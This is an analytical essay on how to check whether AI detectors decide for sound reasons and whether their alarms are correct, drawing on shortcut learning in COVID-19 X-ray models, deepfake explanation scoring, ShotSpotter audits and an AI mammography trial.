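Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined a saliency map, knowledge of the disease and edited images to find out what such networks had learned.

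The researchers rebuilt the networks instead of testing the originals. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, groups had published directions for making their models but not the trained models themselves, and the same directions can produce many different models because training varies randomly. The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of variants.

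Their first training collection followed common practice. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources was therefore correlated with the diagnosis. A network could get the right answer by recognising where an image came from, much as the street camera's detector could by recognising a patrol car. The second collection looked safer because both the positive and negative images came from the region around Valencia in Spain.

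On new images from the collection used in training, the AUC was above 0.99. DeGrave and colleagues report that it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other collection. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The AUC fell whichever collection was used for training, so drawing all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

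A network's performance can drop at a new hospital even if it did not use a shortcut. The new patients might have milder disease, with less to see on the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by counting as positive only those Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks, which some researchers had thought less prone to shortcuts.

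They then used saliency maps to look for the cues. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows on pictures from journals, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these to assess COVID-19. Comparing the maps with radiologists' practice is a simple case of checking a trace against a written standard.

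Next, the team trained a second kind of network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like the positive images, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as it should have, but it also added or removed the side markers and altered the borders of the picture. The original detectors reliably gave the opposite diagnosis for these altered images. This partly answers the objection that developers can test only for shortcuts they have already thought of, because the second network's changes reveal possible shortcuts that nobody had to specify in advance.

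Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images. The results are in log odds, where 0 means even odds and higher numbers mean the network rates COVID-19 as more likely. The last column converts them to probabilities.

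| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Implied probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | About 1 in a million to almost 1 in 2 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | About 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 119 |

The control was 1,000 random changes of the same size. The changes to the markers and shoulders moved the score significantly more than these did. With a threshold at even odds, none of the three edits would have changed the diagnosis, though the second came extremely close, so a test that recorded only the final label would have detected no effect.

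The most important finding for process verification is that some shortcuts can carry over to other hospitals. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as old ones. The difference in patients' position also appeared in both collections. A detector that used such a cue could keep part of its accuracy at a second hospital for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They could measure the loss at the other hospitals, but not how much of the remaining performance came from signs of disease and how much from shortcuts. The edits do show that the markers and shoulders influenced the score.

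Janizek told Physics World that better data helped more than a better network. Checking the training images can catch some problems before anyone trains a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* uses classifiers that each respond to only one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a detector could use that property too. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness and contrast, like the planted colour tint, affect the whole picture, so a saliency map would have been little help in finding these shortcuts.

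### Forged pictures and voices

Forgeries provide a record of exactly where the evidence is, which X-rays and street clips usually lack. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022) took real videos of faces and pasted in only the eyes, nose or mouth from fake versions of the same videos. Everything outside that region was genuine, so they could measure how much of a saliency map lay on the forgery without asking an expert to outline it. In one example, 18 per cent of the map lay on the altered parts. They also counted how many of the 100 most relevant pixels fell inside the altered region, since the visible flaw may be much smaller than the whole mouth.

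They chose their saliency method with a deletion test before comparing its maps with the altered regions, which is the right order. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) also tested faithfulness by altering the parts of a fake that each of five methods marked.

Knowing which part of a face was forged doesn't fully settle which parts a detector should use. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of a smiling mouth under frowning eyes. If only the mouth is fake, a detector that compares it with the eyes is using a sound method, but any part of the explanation map that highlights the eyes counts as an error. They accept this because a person who asks why a video is fake expects to see the forged part. That is a good reason to choose one explanation over another to show a user, but a weaker reason to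 call the detector unsound.

The Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2026 competition, asked for reasons in words. As Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, describe it, each team labelled 200,000 hidden test images real or fake and wrote a detailed and a simple explanation for each. The detection score is macro F1. The explanation score compares the team's text with a reference text:

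explanation score = 0.4 × (similarity of wording and readability) + 0.6 × (average of the entity and evidence scores)

The entity score measures whether the explanation names the right objects, and the evidence score measures whether it names the right flaws. A language model extracts the objects and flaws from the team's explanation and from the reference, then checks which ones the other text supports. If a team names a hand and a lamp and the reference names only the hand, half of the team's objects are right and none is missing, which gives an entity score of 0.67. The organisers added these scores because an explanation can be worded much like the reference and still contain a serious mistake, such as attaching the right flaw to the wrong object. The final score is the average of the detection and explanation scores.

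| Team | Detection | Entities | Evidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Sleuth | 0.942 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.761 |
| Antvengers | 0.948 | 0.508 | 0.394 | 0.755 |
| MSUteam | 0.934 | 0.499 | 0.393 | 0.746 |
| Team1 | 0.917 | 0.516 | 0.402 | 0.738 |
| HIT VIRLAB | 0.926 | 0.447 | 0.344 | 0.725 |

All five teams were much better at detecting fakes than at explaining them. Antvengers detected fakes best but came second overall, while Team1 had the weakest detection but the second-best entity and evidence scores. Narang and colleagues reasonably conclude that detecting and explaining are distinct abilities.

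However, the separate scores don't verify the process. The reference text describes the image, so a high explanation score means that the explanation is right about the image. The score doesn't measure whether the detector used the flaws that the explanation names. A language model that received only the label, as in the pipeline with a separate explainer described earlier, could score well with reasons that played no part in the decision. The competition measures whether a system can give good reasons for a verdict, which is useful to a fact-checker but doesn't show a developer whether the detector has learned a shortcut.

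Fake-speech detectors show why that matters. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) reports that Ge, Patino and colleagues found that such detectors rely on artefacts in the non-speech parts of recordings. Some also concentrate on particular time intervals or frequency bands.

Whether this is unsound depends on which property of the silence the detector uses. In two widely used test collections, genuine recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end than fake ones. That difference reflects how someone assembled the recordings rather than how a machine produces speech, so relying on it is a shortcut. Other fakes contain digital silence, a stretch with no signal, where a microphone in a real room would pick up faint background noise. This can be evidence of a fake, but a forger can remove it by adding a recording of an empty room. King describes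 such an edit as a trivial and highly effective attack.

One group trimmed the silences from its training recordings and got one of the best results on the older of the two collections, so removing the shortcut did not have to reduce accuracy.

A cue that a detector relies on can also become unsound. Many current speech generators use neural codecs, programs that compress speech into a short code and rebuild it, and detectors can recognise the traces they leave. King expects that internet calls may soon use the same codecs. A detector that now does well by recognising those traces would then flag ordinary callers as synthetic, even though its process had not changed.

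### Cues that people cannot see

All these standards are based on human knowledge, but a detector may use evidence that people don't recognize. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes 38 X-rays from patients with confirmed COVID-19 that the original radiologist had marked as normal. The model flagged 17 of them, while most of the radiologists in the study saw no sign of the disease. Those radiologists could not have outlined the evidence, so an overlap test would have had little to compare the model's map with.

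Baldassarre and colleagues blurred a forgery detector's training videos to remove fine detail, hoping that it would rely on flaws people can see. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.82 on one collection and from 0.80 to 0.66 on another, and the maps did not consistently improve. Part of the drop may have come from training on blurred videos but testing on sharp ones. Still, the result fits the view that fine detail carries real information about forgeries, and that a detector restricted to visible flaws would miss more of them.

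The objection is a strong argument against treating disagreement with experts as proof of a fault. It doesn't show that a strange cue is sound, because a shortcut can look exactly like superhuman perception. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited would also have flagged some X-rays in which a radiologist saw nothing, if the corner lettering resembled that on the positive images. The 17 correct flags would mean little if the model also flagged nearly half of the normal X-rays from healthy people.

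So a reviewer who finds an unfamiliar cue should treat it as suspect and try to explain it. She can test whether it still works on recordings from other cameras, hospitals or speech generators, though the shortcuts that kept working across hospitals show that passing this test isn't enough. She can keep the source fixed and compare cases that differ only in the condition of interest, such as X-rays of COVID-19 patients and other patients from the same machine in the same week. She can also look for a mechanism. Digital silence is convincing evidence partly because engineers understand why a computer produces it and a microphone doesn't. If a cue passes the first two tests but nobody can find a mechanism, it seems reasonable to use the detector with caution and keep looking for one, at least where a second source of evidence can catch the detector's mistakes.

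### The right region for the wrong reason

Close agreement with an expert can also be misleading. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* points out that a map can sit on the correct anatomy and still be unrelated to the prediction. Even a faithful map gives only a location, so a highlighted patch over the lungs could come from a network that recognises the contrast setting of a particular X-ray machine instead of pneumonia.

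*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a possible example. Bassi and Attux built a system that isolated the lungs and then classified them, and its relevance maps marked areas that radiologists also considered important for COVID-19. But their experiments still showed signs of bias from the image collections. Cutting away the corners of an X-ray removes the letters and arrows but doesn't change the sharpness or contrast of the lungs.

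The risk is greater when developers train a detector to produce approved maps. The experiments with planted shortcuts showed that this training can change the map much more than it changes the basis of the decision. The overlap score is then no longer independent evidence, because the developer has used it as a target. Such training may still do some good, but the developer has to judge the result by a test that was not a training target.

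Edits within the approved region are a good choice. She could film an actor in the same street, making the same arm movement, first with a replica pistol and then with a phone, without adding a flash or bang to either clip. The map should mark the hand both times. If it does and the scores are the same, the detector is responding to the right region but not to the pistol.

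## Finding out whether the decision was correct

A detector that relies on the right cues can still raise mostly false alarms if shootings are rare enough. Suppose the city's detector checks 100,000 clips, of which 20 show a shooting. It catches 95 per cent of the shootings and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the other clips.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 19 | 1 | 20 |
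| No shooting | 100 | 99,880 | 99,980 |
| Total | 119 | 99,881 | 100,000 |

Precision is 19 ÷ 119, or 16 per cent, so about five in six alarms are false. This is not apparent from the overall accuracy, because the detector classifies about 99.9 per cent of the clips correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.98 per cent correctly.

The city won't find the figure of 16 per cent in its records, because police can't confirm every real shooting. The gunman may pick up the casings, or nobody may have been watching. If police can confirm 70 per cent of real shootings and never confirm a false alarm, they will confirm about 13 of the 119 alarms, or 11 per cent. To get from that figure back to precision, the city has to divide:

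precision = share of alarms confirmed ÷ share of real shootings that police can confirm

The second share is usually unknown. If police could confirm only 20 per cent of real shootings, the same 11 per cent would mean that more than half of the alarms were real.

### Shootings that raised no alarm

An investigator who follows up all 119 alarms still learns nothing about the detector's sensitivity. If the clips had contained 60 shootings and the detector had caught the same 19, its sensitivity would be 32 per cent instead of 95, but the investigator's files would be the same. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, although "verification" here means checking the outcome, not the process. It arises whenever people check mainly the cases that a test has flagged.

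The standard remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too, but rare events require a large sample. Suppose staff watch 1,000 of the 99,881 unflagged clips and find no shooting. A rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by the sample size, here 3 in 1,000, so the unflagged clips could still include about 300 shootings. Staff can improve on this by checking more of the clips where misses are likely. If 900 unflagged clips scored between 0.5 and 0.8, staff could watch all of those and a random 1% of the rest, counting each shooting found among the rest as 100.

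Watching clips won't reveal a shooting that happened behind a bus, though. To find it, the city needs a record that doesn't depend on the camera, such as emergency calls or hospital admissions. Evaluators in Durham, North Carolina, used such records to test ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that American police forces use to detect gunfire. Its software flags suspicious sounds, and an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, listens to them and decides whether to alert the police.

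The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) covers a twelve-month pilot and lists 52 known incidents in which somebody was wounded or killed. ShotSpotter sent an alert for 26 of them, while people reported 50 of them to 911. With so few incidents, the margin of error on ShotSpotter's 50 per cent alert rate runs from about 36 to 64 per cent. ShotSpotter is meant mainly for outdoor gunfire, so any indoor shootings on the list would make it look worse than it is.

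The Durham figures also show how a detector's own reports can inflate its measured detection rate. Of 282 confirmed gunshots in the pilot area, ShotSpotter alone reported 26 per cent, 911 callers alone reported 40 per cent, and both reported 34 per cent. ShotSpotter's total is therefore 60 per cent, but that includes gunshots that are on the list only because ShotSpotter reported them. Among the gunshots that callers reported, which would have been on the list anyway, it detected 34 out of every 74, or 46 per cent.

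### Records that are incomplete, late or altered

Even for alerts that police investigate, the result depends on what counts as the truth. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) applied several reference standards to alerts in another North Carolina city. These are its results for alerts without an accompanying 911 call.

| What counts as confirmation | Share of alerts confirmed |
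|---|---|
| Any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report in the police's log of alerts | 23.7% |
| An incident number in the dispatch records | 17.8% |
| A match in the city's published data on crimes against persons | 1.5% |

The last standard is clearly too strict for judging a gunshot detector, since a shot that hits a wall may not be a crime against a person. The first may be too generous, because an entry in any of a long list of fields, even a case report, was enough to meet it. Nobody can choose the right standard from the numbers alone.

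A city can handle this by recording three results instead of two: confirmed, ruled out and unresolved. Counting every unresolved alarm as false gives the lowest possible precision, and counting them all as true gives the highest. To narrow the range, detectives could investigate a random sample of unresolved alarms much more thoroughly than usual, with door-to-door enquiries and private camera footage. The findings would show roughly how much real gunfire the city's ordinary investigations fail to confirm.

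Some evidence arrives late. A wounded man may walk into a hospital the next day, or a laboratory may match a casing to a gun months afterwards. Gettleman and Kendall note that police can add information to an alert's record after the first response, so its result can change. If a city compares January's alarms with June's in early July, police have had about five more months to confirm the January alarms. The city should score every alarm after the same delay, perhaps six months, and record the date of each assessment.

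The response to an alarm can also change the record. If officers answering a false alarm stop a passer-by and find an unlicensed pistol, police may record the alarm as a gun crime. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counts 239 cases of unlawful possession of a handgun among the gun crimes that police recorded after alerts, though possession doesn't establish that anyone fired. The records can also miss a real shooting, because police may record a bullet hole in a parked car as criminal damage, which the Inspector General did not count as a gun crime.

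Residents may change their behaviour as well. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a study of St. Louis in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by roughly 30 per cent after the city installed ShotSpotter. People may stop calling because they assume the system has already alerted the police. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who relies on 911 calls to find missed shootings will find fewer once the system is running, so the system's sensitivity will appear to rise.

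Hospital records are less affected by this, because a gunshot wound needs treatment whether or not an alarm went off. A city can also run a new detector for a few months before launch and store its alarms without showing them to anyone, so that they don't change anyone's behaviour. After launch, the person who decides whether a shooting took place should not see the detector's score.

Results also vary with time and place. On a night of fireworks, the false-alarm rate might triple to 0.3 per cent, which would give 300 false alarms in 100,000 clips and cut precision from 16 to 6 per cent. In a quiet month with five shootings instead of 20, precision would fall to between 4 and 5 per cent even if the detector worked as before. In Fayetteville, the confirmed share of alerts without a 911 call ranged from 18.1 per cent in one zone to 29.4 per cent in another. The city therefore has to state the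 place and period for each test result, and repeat the test after a software update or a change in the streets.

### From the average to a single alarm

An officer has to decide about a single alarm. The detector's score might help her, but only if she knows how reliable it is. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that nine in ten clips with a score of 0.9 show a shooting. Suppose the city sorts its 119 alarms by score.

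| Score | Alarms | Real shootings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 15 | 9 | 60% |

This detector is badly overconfident. The city can correct for this by displaying the observed share instead of the score, so a clip scored 0.97 appears on the officer's screen as "about 60 per cent". This stops the officer from reading 0.97 as near certainty, but it doesn't make the detector any better at telling shootings from other events.

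The corrected figure is still rough, because nine out of fifteen is a small sample, with a margin of error from about 36 to 80 per cent. The figure also depends on the base rate and the number of false alarms. If fireworks tripled the false alarms in the 0.95 to 1.00 band from 6 to 18, the same score would mean a 33 per cent chance of a shooting. Good calibration isn't enough to make a detector useful. A detector that gave every clip a probability of 0.02 per cent would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but it wouldn't distinguish shootings from other sounds.

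For an officer who knows only that the alarm went off, 16 per cent is the right figure to start from. About 16 in a hundred such alarms are real, but she can't tell which ones from the alarm alone. Once she learns something more about this alarm, she needs the figure for alarms that share that feature. Suppose residents call to report gunfire in 40 per cent of real alarms and 4 per cent of false ones. Of the 119 alarms, about 7.6 real ones and 4 false ones would have a call. The chance of a shooting would then be 66 per cent with a call and 11 per cent without one.

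The contrast was similar in Fayetteville, where police confirmed 67.2 per cent of alerts that came with a 911 call and 23.7 per cent of the others. These figures measure how often police confirmed gunfire, not how often it occurred, and callers may be more likely to report gunfire that leaves evidence. Still, an officer with half a minute could reasonably use the presence of a call to decide how urgently to respond.

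Narrowing the group soon leaves too few cases to count. The city may never have had another alarm from this camera, at this hour, with a film crew across the road. Calling the film crew is then more useful than any population figure.

### Harmless scenes that look violent

Assurance, the third layer of a layered explanation, includes the claim that the system "does the right thing" in general. A large random test doesn't check this claim very well. A hundred thousand ordinary clips might contain a dozen street dances and no film shoots, so the detector could be wrong about every dance without much effect on its false-alarm rate.

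Preece and Cerutti illustrated assurance with a marketplace dance that looks like a fight. One such scene in an explanation is not enough to test a detector, but a few hundred are. The city could collect near misses, which are harmless scenes that resemble a shooting, and report the detector's results on each kind separately. It should also include real shootings that are hard to see or hear, because otherwise a detector that never raised an alarm would pass. The results might look like this.

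| Test set | Clips | Alarms | Share that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street dances | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Fireworks | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Film shoots with blanks | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Shootings in poor light or heavy traffic | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The detector's false-alarm rate on fireworks is 150 times its rate on clips in general, and its rate on film shoots is much higher still. But how much each weakness matters depends on how often such scenes occur. If 200 of the 100,000 clips contain fireworks, they cause about 30 of the 100 false alarms. If five contain film shoots, those cause four. The developer should probably work on fireworks first and handle film shoots by checking a list of permits.

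Such a test set is unsuitable for calculating precision, because the tester decided how many clips of each kind to include. Even if none of the 300 dances had raised an alarm, the true alarm rate for dances could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the same rule of thumb as before.

The near misses can also test the uncertainty measure that Preece and Cerutti proposed for this layer. A detector that reports uncertainty should report more of it for a dance that resembles a fight than for an empty pavement. If it reports the same uncertainty for both, the measure doesn't show that the detector accounted for a second interpretation of the scene.

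The main weakness of these tests is that somebody has to think of the near misses. This is harder in the military settings Preece and Cerutti had in mind, where situations change quickly, real training data are scarce and opponents try to deceive the algorithms. A city can keep its collection up to date by adding the false alarms it discovers. It also has to keep some clips away from the developer, who could otherwise train the detector on the test. The assurance layer could then contain a modest, checkable claim, such as "raised an alarm on 3 of 300 street dances in a test last month", with a link to the clips.

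### The dispute over gunshot detection

SoundThinking's published figures for ShotSpotter differ widely from the results of city audits. According to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, SoundThinking claims 97 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Edgeworth, which SoundThinking commissioned, examined the company's data for 2019 to 2021 and found accuracy of 97.69 per cent.

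The explanation lies largely in how the company finds errors. Its clients report possible mistakes, and the company decides whether each one was a mistake and keeps a count. An alert that the police never question is therefore never counted as an error. In the running example, suppose police reported only five of the 100 false alarms, because in the other 95 cases they found an empty street and couldn't prove that nobody had fired. The company would then count 114 of the 119 alarms as correct, or 96 per cent, although the true precision was 16 per cent. Edgeworth's audit can show that the company's arithmetic is correct, but it can't find errors that nobody reported.

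The Chicago Office of Inspector General used police records instead. Between January 2020 and May 2021, officers responded to 50,176 alerts, of which 41,830 have a recorded outcome. The outcome was a likely gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 10.9 per cent of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1 per cent of all alerts. The most common code, "Other Police Service", covered 70.5 per cent of recorded outcomes, so the records don't distinguish a firework from a shooting that left no trace.

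If every gun-crime finding correctly confirmed an alert, the precision of Chicago's alerts (the share triggered by real gunfire) depends on how much real gunfire the police could confirm. The findings therefore don't show that nine in ten alerts were false.

| Share of real gunfire that police can confirm | Precision implied by Chicago's 10.9% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 20% | 55% |
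| 11% | 99% |

If nearly all the alerts were real, police missed the evidence of a gun crime in about nine of every ten real incidents, which seems unlikely as an average. In Fayetteville, officers found shell casings after 52.5 per cent of the alerts that came with a 911 call. But those were probably the more serious incidents, and a single shot into the air late at night would be harder to confirm. The Chicago figures are compatible with a precision far above 11 per cent, but they don't support one near 97 per cent.

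New York's records are a little more informative, because police there separate alerts they could not confirm from alerts they judged unfounded, such as those set off by firecrackers. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* of its ShotSpotter agreement covers 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), judged 47 unfounded (5 per cent) and could not confirm the other 771 (82 per cent). Precision was therefore between 13 per cent, if all the unconfirmed alerts were false, and 95 per cent, if they were all real. In the months the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent.

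The police department objected that its figures include only what officers establish at the scene and that the true number of shootings may be higher. The objection is reasonable, but nobody could test it because the department did not track later confirmations. The department also defined confirmation fairly generously, counting a 911 call that reported a shooting.

The contract between the department and the company measured something else:

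performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)

The formula resembles sensitivity, but its numerator counts every alert, true or false, so false alarms raise the score. In July 2022 ShotSpotter sent 95 alerts in Manhattan and missed 18 confirmed shootings, so it scored 84 per cent (95 ÷ 113) against a target of 90. Another 67 false alarms would have raised the score to 90 per cent (162 ÷ 180). If Manhattan's alerts were confirmed at that month's citywide rate of 20 per cent, ShotSpotter would have caught 19 of 37 confirmed shootings, or about half, which is close to the result from Durham.

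In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking argues that the Inspector General examined how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are largely fair, and the Inspector General had acknowledged the gaps in the records. The company also disputes the Fayetteville evaluation's account of unconfirmed alerts. But Gettleman and Kendall had said that they could not tell false alarms from gunfire that left no evidence, and so could not assess ShotSpotter's accuracy. An unconfirmed alert can't be counted as either a proven error or a correct detection.

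One way around the problem is to compare alerts with 911 calls under the same reference standard. In Fayetteville, 17.8 per cent of alerts without a call led to an incident number, compared with 18.0 per cent of 911 calls without an alert. In Kansas City, alerts were 15 per cent more likely than 911 calls to end up as "unfounded", according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. Researchers on that project explain in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that they lacked the data to find out why, though ShotSpotter may sometimes mistake other loud noises for gunfire. The comparison isn't quite even, because a caller can also point officers to the right doorway or serve as a witness. Still, it suggests that low confirmation rates are partly due to gunfire itself and not just to the detector.

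Newer evidence has not settled the matter. In *CSU Findings Affirm ShotSpotter’s Accuracy and Value*, the vendor, SoundThinking, interprets a two-year evaluation as showing that the system accurately detected and located gunfire. The city commissioned the evaluation from Cleveland State University, and it was published in August 2025. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Phoenix, by contrast, has just renewed its contract for $6 million, although Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports that there is limited data to show that the technology is effective.

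### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening also looks for something rare, and most women it clears get no further tests at the time. But missed cancers usually keep growing, and many cause symptoms before the next appointment. Cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds are called interval cancers, and counting them gives researchers a check on misses that police don't have.

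*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI sorted the X-rays for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The researchers then counted cancers diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

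The table combines their results with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The approximate numbers of cancers are calculated from the published rates. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
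| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which is 338 ÷ 420 for the AI group. The difference in sensitivity between the groups was statistically significant, and the AI group did not have more false alarms.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and 1.18 is just below the corresponding ratio of 1.20. They did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the margin of error includes ratios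 above 1.

The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with care for the same reason. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had about 420 and the standard group 355. Chance may account for part of the gap. The rest were probably slow-growing cancers that would have been found at a later screening or never. Finding such a cancer raised the measured sensitivity of the AI group, but overlooking a similar one did not lower that of the standard group. However, Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the place where they began, which is evidence against the extra cancers being mostly harmless.

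So the reference standard in the trial was imperfect too. The researchers could handle this because they counted later cancers among all the women, whether or not screening had flagged them, and because random assignment exposed both groups to the same gaps in the evidence. Gunfire can't be checked again later in this way, because a shot lasts a fraction of a second, and if it hits nobody and nobody reports it, the evidence only gets harder to find.

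The higher base rate also helped precision. About 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group had a recorded cancer, forty times the rate of shootings in the running example. So precision is still around 30 per cent, even though the false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent is fifteen times the street detector's.

Follow-up takes time, however. The women entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A hospital that buys the software's latest version has to assume that it works at least as well as the version tested. The results also measure how radiologists performed with AI, so they don't show how often the software alone would have been right.

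A city could copy part of this design by switching the detector on in randomly chosen districts and using hospital records to count gunshot wounds in all districts, whether or not there was an alarm. The obstacle would be the small number of cases. The Swedish researchers had about 775 cancers. At Durham's rate of 52 woundings and killings a year, a city would need about fifteen years to collect as many cases, and hospital records would still leave out the shots that hit nobody.

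## Whether one layer can stand in for the other

Both checks are expensive, so a city will be tempted to pay for one and treat it as a substitute for the other. It could argue that there is no need to examine how a detector works if it has a good record, or to confirm an alarm if the process behind it was sound.

### Relying on a good record

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses two papers on medicine that defend relying on a system's track record. London (2019) argued that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that it makes no sense to hold a machine to a stricter standard. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. Durán and Jongsma (2021) generalized the argument as computational reliabilism,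 the view that a doctor can be justified in trusting a system's recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system is reliable, even if nobody can explain the dose.

Durán and Jongsma require more than good test results for reliability, though. As Buijsman explains it, a system that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail even if it did well in tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. A shooting detector that relied on a patrol car's blue lights would presumably fail for the same reason. But the fault in the face system is obvious from its input, whereas someone would have to discover that the shooting detector used the lights. So this version of the argument still needs some process verification.

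Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, even though researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They also argue that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. They imagine a simple, open and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that lowers patients' chances if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule, and understanding it gives them a reason to distrust the system.

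The sports car example is also a good reason to examine the process. Someone reading the rule would spot the fault at once, but someone with only the allocation records would find it only by thinking to compare patients by the cars they drove.

Babic and colleagues distinguish the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that make the decision right, and argue that justifying the decision requires only the second kind. They compare this to an appeal, in which the appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out the trial judge's true motives. An officer who sees a pistol on the screen likewise has a good reason to send a unit, even if the detector reacted to a patrol car's lights. This works for alarms that a person inspects, but not for a shooting that the detector missed because no patrol car was nearby, since nobody is looking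 at that clip.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators should put more weight on validation, with independent testing before and after a system goes into use. They classify systems by validity and explainability, and warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity. Their classification does not include soundness. A blue-light detector with a faithful saliency map and good test results could count as both valid and explainable until street conditions changed.

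### What the record leaves out

Buijsman argues that defenders of reliability treat a procedure as justified by its results alone, although none of them puts it that way. The philosopher John Rawls called a similar idea imperfect procedural justice. On this account, a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently.

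Critics reply that people are owed more than good average results. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants should have the chance to be heard even when a hearing isn't needed to reach the right result. Similarly, a man whom the police stop after a false alarm could want to know why they stopped him so that he can dispute the reason, and he can't learn that from a precision of 95 per cent. Better test results would not resolve this objection, because it is about the chance to contest a decision rather than about accuracy.

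Buijsman also challenges the argument on its own terms, questioning whether an accurate system leads to accurate decisions. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The control group was right 55.5 per cent of the time, while people advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate were right 53.9 per cent of the time. They usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed, which is why its advice didn't make them more accurate. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

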